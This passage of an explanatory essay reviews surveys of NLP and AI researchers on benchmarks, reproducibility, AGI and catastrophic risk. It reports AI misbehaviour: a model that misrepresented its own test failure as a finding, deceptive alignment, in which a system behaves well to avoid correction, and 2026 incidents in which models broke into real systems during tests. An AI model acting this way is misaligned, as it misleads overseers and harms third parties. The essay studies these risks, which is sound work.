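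About 56% of students called current systems intelligent, while 77% of senior researchers disagreed. Most respondents worked in academia, and the authors suspect that people especially interested in intelligence were more likely to take part.

The same respondents ticked the abilities they thought current systems lacked, and only 36% ticked language understanding. Højer and colleagues read this as a change since the even split of 2022, but the comparison is unreliable. The 2022 statement was about what some text-only model could achieve in principle, while the 2025 question was about existing products, many of which handled images. The 2025 respondents also came from many more fields. Leaving a box unticked is also much weaker evidence of a belief than agreeing with a statement, since 47% of respondents left "embodiment" unticked and presumably few of them believed that ChatGPT had a body.

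The survey shows that researchers treat intelligence and understanding as separate questions. Of the respondents, 71% denied that the systems were intelligent and 36% said they lacked understanding, so at least 35% denied intelligence without saying that understanding was missing. It is therefore wrong to cite the remaining 29% as the share of researchers who think language models understand language.

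### How a benchmark fails

In the metasurvey, 88% of respondents said that the field focused too much on optimizing benchmark scores. This was one of the survey's largest majorities, and well above the 65% that respondents had predicted. Four of the survey's eleven authors had helped to create SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks published in 2019. The best system at its launch scored about 71, against an estimated 90 for humans, but by January 2021 models had passed the human score. This is an example of saturation, in which nearly every strong system scores close to the maximum and a test can no longer distinguish between them. More than a year later, about half of respondents denied that a text-only model could ever understand language, so they evidently did not think that a high score on a "language understanding" benchmark demonstrated understanding.

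Respondents had reason to doubt that benchmarks can show whether a model understands language. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple program that saw only the second sentence, so it could not compare the two. It still got 67% right on a popular dataset, where guessing would have got about a third. The people paid to write the sentences had left clues by using words like "nobody" when they needed a contradiction. A high score could therefore come from learning the writers' habits.

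Test questions also leak into training data, since developers collect much of it from the internet. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new questions, but a fifth of the test has leaked and the model has memorized those answers. It will score 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%, and no one can tell from the score alone that eight of those points came from the leak. Developers can also inflate scores without a leak, by trying many versions of a system and publishing the one that happens to score best, or by training on material made to resemble the test.

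Better tests would not end every dispute, because researchers disagree about what the tasks are. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked 46 practitioners, most of them academic researchers, to rate from 1 to 6 how clearly and consistently the field defined eight common tasks. Machine translation averaged 5.26 and natural language inference only 3.93. Practitioners also tended to rate benchmarks as worse for tasks they considered poorly defined. Subramonian and colleagues class language understanding as an "essentially contested" idea, meaning that people agree it is important but disagree about what it looks like. This may partly explain why so few respondents to the 2022 Metasurvey thought a text-only test could measure it.

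### What replaced the old tests

One response was Chatbot Arena, a site that researchers at Berkeley launched in 2023. Users type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings like those in chess, where a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64%. Users keep supplying new questions, so there is no fixed list of answers to memorize. But critics point out that voters may prefer long, neatly formatted or flattering answers, and often can't tell whether an answer is correct.

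Developers can tune for these rankings as well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, but each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high.

Other researchers kept their questions secret or replaced them regularly, which helps against leaks but not against saturation. When Højer and colleagues asked which tests measure intelligence, 62% of respondents said none existed yet. The most popular test, chosen by 37%, was one of generalization, meaning performance on material unlike the training data. The ARC puzzles are a well-known example, and their third version consists of unfamiliar games that a system has to figure out without instructions.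 OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on it, and 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath problems. Mantell and Stewart (October 2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models won over 90% of runs of the strategy game Slay the Spire at its base difficulty, after struggling to beat it six months earlier.

The newest tests use longer tasks that look more like paid work, and models do worse on some of them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave popular models job tasks from more than 50 industries, and in July 2026 the models scored below 25%, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026). Which jobs to include is controversial. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as other tests do. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks from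 fields where they expect advanced models to matter most, such as chip design and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. That selection is reasonable for tracking the most capable models, but an average over such tasks is a poor measure of how well models do work in general.

Epoch AI went further and graded models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and applied the standards they expect of employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand over the task. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* still calls this a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer.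 It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

In a second round in November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. This is good evidence that benchmarks still don't measure something important about real work.

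Epoch's test is also limited, because it covers only a handful of tasks at one small organization, whose staff also do the grading. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The decision makes sense, but a test that drops the tasks models have mastered will tend to keep showing failures and miss some of their progress.

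The field has mostly moved from chasing old benchmarks to chasing new ones. OpenAI still introduces a model with a list of scores, and new tests often saturate within a year or two. Their quality is also uneven. Mantell and Stewart report that of eight benchmarks Epoch AI had recently reviewed, one was graded "verified", three were flawed and four came with too little information to judge. The new benchmarks are still an improvement, because a developer who tunes a model to do an hour of office work well has made something useful even if the score is inflated, whereas tuning a model to choose between "implies" and "contradicts" rarely produced anything useful. The 88% were right about the old tests, and their complaint still applies to the new ones, though less strongly.

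### Dubious science and reproducibility

Respondents' doubts extended beyond benchmarks. In the metasurvey, 67% agreed that most published NLP research was "of dubious scientific value", about 19 points more than respondents had predicted. Michael and colleagues suggest that respondents may have underestimated this share because critics keep quiet in public, or because others dismiss the critics they hear as unrepresentative. Respondents were also unsure what "dubious" covered. It could mean unsound work with meaningless results, which would be a damning verdict, or only minor or fragile findings, which are common in most sciences.

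One part of this, whether other people can repeat a result, is easier to study. In *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) ran the same survey in 2022 and 2024, each time with 149 researchers, 125 in NLP and 24 in other machine learning. In 2024, 120 of the 149 had tried to recreate someone else's work within the past five years. Only three of the 120 always got broadly the same results, and 42% did so always or frequently. Most had trouble obtaining the code, data or other materials, or getting them to run. Of the 82 who had tried to recreate their own work, all but six usually succeeded, which suggests that much of the problem is what authors don't share.

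Nearly all respondents (97%) thought that work in the field should be easy to reproduce, but only 9% were happy with how the field handled reproducibility, down from about 17% in 2022. When Thomson and colleagues grouped the answers by theme, they found significant increases in attempts to reproduce work and in awareness of the problem. They found no significant increase in the steps researchers take to make their own work reproducible, and the share who always release their data fell by six points. None of these questions repeats the 2022 statement about dubious science, and people who care about reproducibility were probably more likely to answer. Still, the results give little reason to think that the 67% who agreed with that statement would have become much more content by 2024.

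Researchers may also overstate how often they follow good research practices. In the 2024 survey, 77% said that they always or frequently release the code for their models. But *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) found that only 46% of 10,405 checklists submitted with papers to NLP conferences promised open code. Human evaluation is the usual remedy for untrustworthy automatic scores, and two thirds of respondents said that they always or frequently include it when they report such scores. But Thomson and colleagues cite a review of ACL papers from 2022 to 2024 in which only 21 of the 115 papers with an evaluation included human evaluation.

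## AGI, social upheaval and the 36% who found catastrophe plausible

The survey's most widely reported result comes from a group of four statements about AGI and the largest effects AI might have. Michael and colleagues gave each statement a short label for their charts, but respondents saw only the full text. The difference between the labels and the full text mattered later, when journalists reported the results.

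| Label in the charts | What respondents read | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is an important concern | Understanding how AGI might develop, with its benefits and risks, "should be a significant priority for NLP researchers" | 58% |
| Recent progress is moving us towards AGI | Large-scale machine learning, including language modeling and reinforcement learning, has recently taken "significant steps toward the development of AGI" | 57% |
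| AI could soon lead to revolutionary societal change | This century, automation by AI "could plausibly lead to economic restructuring and societal changes" as big as the Industrial Revolution or bigger | 73% |
| AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe | A catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", caused by "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems", is plausible | 36% |

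Respondents who wanted AGI to be a priority were more likely to think recent work was a step towards it (74%, against 37% of those who didn't). But 23% of all respondents found change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution plausible while rejecting AGI as a priority. These views are compatible, because software that did most office work could transform an economy without matching people at everything.

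### What the 36% agreed to

"Plausible" doesn't specify a probability, so the 36% can include people who think a catastrophe very unlikely in any given year. A 0.2% chance each year would mean about a 14% chance of at least one catastrophe in the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 (1 − 0.998^78), which many people would call plausible.

The statement also covered very different events. *Survey of NLP Researchers* reports that the comments showed a wide range of interpretations, including a system that fails under conditions unlike its training data and sets off a weapons launch. Older software came close to causing a launch in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The statement covers both that sort of accident and a highly capable system that pursues its own goals and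 that nobody can stop, so the 36% is not the share of researchers who think AI might turn against humanity.

Some respondents objected to the idea that software makes decisions at all, since people choose the training data, the design and where to use the system. Others thought "all-out nuclear war" was too extreme and said they would have agreed to something milder. Michael and colleagues infer that 36% understates how many respondents were seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. That inference is reasonable for harm in general, but the figure could just as easily overstate concern about catastrophe on this scale, because someone can call an outcome plausible and still think it unlikely.

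Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in NLP (53%). The second group contained only about 85 people, so its figure has a margin of error of roughly 11 points. Among everyone else, the rate must have been about 30%. Michael and colleagues suggest that present-day technology has harmed these groups disproportionately, which may make them more pessimistic about how well people will manage more powerful systems. This is a guess, because the organizers did not ask for reasons.

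Most respondents who found a catastrophe plausible also expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world in future. Of all respondents, 87% expected a good effect, and 23% both expected one and found a catastrophe plausible. This second group may have thought that the benefits outweighed the threat, as the authors suggest. They may also have separated NLP from the rest of AI, since the catastrophe statement covered every kind of machine learning. Still, 60% of those who expected NLP to do harm found a catastrophe plausible, compared with 32% of those who expected it to do good.

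### How "could plausibly" became "will"

Stanford University's AI Index, a widely read annual report, included the survey's results in its April 2023 edition. A few days later, Bove (2023) reported them in Fortune, in *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*. Bove kept the word "could" but described the respondents as researchers surveyed by Stanford. The phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe" matches the chart label, which respondents never saw, as does "soon" in Bove's report that almost three quarters of NLP researchers thought AI might soon bring revolutionary change. The statement they had agreed with covered the period up to the end of the century.

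Other outlets went further. Improve the News headlined its *Survey* with the claim that 36% of researchers "fear" such a catastrophe. IT-Online opened its article by claiming that more than a third of "credible AI experts" believe AI *will* cause a nuclear-level catastrophe this century, and credited the data to Atlas VPN, which sells privacy software. The article later printed the statement itself, though with "possible" in place of "plausible", so an attentive reader could see that the opening was wrong.

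More accurately, in mid-2022 about a third of a small, mostly academic sample of NLP researchers leaned towards agreeing that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe of this size by 2100.

### The arguments behind the answers

People who agreed could point to how AI systems are trained. Developers reward behaviour that scores well rather than writing a system's goals in directly, so the system may learn a goal that matches what they wanted during training but departs from it later. Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which Michael and colleagues cite among the possible sources of the concern. Hubinger and colleagues also described a worse case, in which a system behaves well during training because it has worked out that bad behaviour would lead to correction.

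A flaw like this does limited damage in a chatbot but could do far more in a system that controls weapons, power grids or other AI systems. Competition gives companies and armies a reason to hand control to AI systems before understanding them. The argument depends on AI systems continuing to gain ability and authority for decades, not on the models of 2022 being dangerous.

Those who disagreed could reply that a lot has to go wrong. Somebody must build a system capable of such damage, give it the means, fail to notice the flaw, and fail to stop it in time. If each of these four steps had a 30% chance, given the ones before, the chance of all four would be about 0.8%. An all-out nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and no software failure has come close to that. People also learn from small accidents, as the airline industry did, and add safeguards before a big one. Some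 critics also say that talk of distant disasters distracts from harm that AI does now, but that argument is about priorities, not whether a catastrophe is plausible.

The chance of catastrophe depends heavily on whether small accidents would come first and whether anyone would act on them. A system that hides its flaws gives less warning, and a company in a race has a reason to explain warnings away. If this makes the later steps more likely once the earlier ones have happened, 30% is too low for them. At 50% for each step, the chance of all four is about 6%, compared with 0.8% at 30%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how people who accept the same four steps can disagree about whether catastrophe is plausible, especially when some would call even 0.8% plausible.

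### What later surveys found

The research group AI Impacts ran its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) from June to August, the same summer as the NLP survey. It sent the survey to machine learning researchers who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and received 738 responses. Asked about the long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Asking for a number avoids the ambiguity of "plausible". Extinction is also worse than nuclear war, so these researchers seem to have been no less worried than those in NLP.

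In October 2023, AI Impacts repeated its survey as the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which kept nearly all the questions and reached 2,778 researchers from a wider range of venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's forecast. The term means unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

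Wording had an even larger effect on the timelines. When AI Impacts asked when all human occupations would become fully automatable, which ought to mean nearly the same thing, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later. That gap suggests that neither date deserves much trust as a forecast, though the 13-year shift is still informative because the question's wording stayed the same.

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries and asked an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that AI researchers were not concerned about an existential threat (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). This is compatible with 36% of the Metasurvey's respondents finding catastrophe plausible, because an open question measures what comes to mind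 first. Someone who finds a catastrophe plausible by 2100 may still worry more about misinformation next year. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed, though the question set no date (Tech Brew, 2025).

Severin Field and colleagues instead interviewed 25 researchers at leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025, and published the results in 2026. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, though the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. A sample of 25 can't give a percentage for the whole field, but these researchers described a specific worry that none of the 32 statements in 2022 had mentioned, that AI could speed up its own development.

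By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). These are very different policies, and the combined figure doesn't show how many researchers favoured each. People can also want a slowdown because they worry about jobs or security, without expecting anything like a nuclear war.

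None of these surveys shows that the respondents of 2022 changed their minds. The organizers asked different people different questions, and nobody has surveyed the original 327 again. Even repeating the same question could mislead, because the field has changed. Suppose 36% of established researchers and 56% of newcomers agree with a statement. If newcomers make up half the field, 46% agree overall, even though no one has changed their mind. Surveying the same panel of people repeatedly avoids this problem. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes one such panel, made up of scientists, economists and skilled forecasters who are followed from month to month and were asked about timelines in April and May 2026. But it started too late to provide a 2022 baseline.

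### What had happened by December 2026

The 57% who saw recent work as a step towards AGI look right so far. Their statement named language modeling and reinforcement learning, which developers later combined to build reasoning models. These models now do some of the work of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, so this doesn't mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. On most definitions of AGI, the models of 2022 were a significant step towards it, though someone who thinks AGI requires a quite different kind of system can still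 deny that any of this work leads there.

The 58% who wanted AGI to be a priority also look better in hindsight, though theirs was a value judgment that nobody can prove. Conitzer argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that today's systems make it plausible that an AI could design a better AI, which designs a better one still, and that there are no clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. Conitzer also analyses the decision to start this process as a game in which another party faces the same choice. In such games, both sides may go ahead because each fears the other will, even if both would prefer that neither did. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion" and urged governments to act (Stan, *The window for action may close*, 2026).

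The events closest to the catastrophe statement happened during security tests. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given them internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed intrusions by their own models (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, September 2026).

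Both sides of the 2022 argument can cite these incidents. The models took harmful steps that nobody had intended, which weakens the objection that AI "decisions" are really human ones. But human error in setting up the tests made the break-ins possible, and the harm was far less than that of a war. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin credits the year's incidents and researchers' warnings with moving self-improving AI to the centre of public debate. Sceptics of catastrophe count on this kind of reaction, although Martin also thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

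Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed as a best guess in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, safety currently depends mainly on limits in capability that the companies are working hard to remove. This supports the 36% better than the break-ins do, even though METR thinks the present risk is low.

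The evidence of economic upheaval is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reported that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. US output per hour grew 2.1% over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026), which is at the low end of the range of growth over the past two years.

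An industrial revolution might not look more dramatic at this stage. Economic historians estimate that British output per head grew by well under 1% a year in the first decades of the Industrial Revolution, so someone watching productivity at the time could easily have missed it. The views of both the 73% and the 36% concern the period up to 2100. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 0.2%, the chance of four years without one would be more than 99%, so the lack of a catastrophe since 2022 is almost no evidence against the 36%'s view.

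### Regulation

Only 41% of respondents agreed that "the development and deployment of NLP systems should be regulated by governments". Michael and colleagues intended this as a weak statement that anyone who wanted any rules at all could accept, but many respondents evidently read more into it. They commented that the answer depended on the use, on whether the rules covered development or only deployment, and on whether general laws about privacy or energy counted. The average prediction was accurate, but 31% of respondents expected no more than 20% of their peers to agree, and so greatly underestimated support for regulation.

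The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, a year before the survey, and adopted it in 2024. The Act makes several of the distinctions that respondents found lacking in the statement. It bans a few uses, sets strict duties for high-risk ones such as screening job applicants, and leaves most others largely alone. Developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, have separate duties. A researcher who opposed regulating "NLP systems" as a whole could consistently support a law like this. A later amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

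Later opinion leans towards caution, though none of these sources repeats the question from 2022. Tech Brew reported that four in ten respondents to the UCL survey opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% favoured it. Field's interviewees disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines", but almost all supported rules that make companies more transparent.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They argued that the world may need the option to slow down and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to do so alone, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories were not a random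 sample, so their number can't show what most employees think, but it does show considerable demand for government involvement inside the companies that regulation would affect most.
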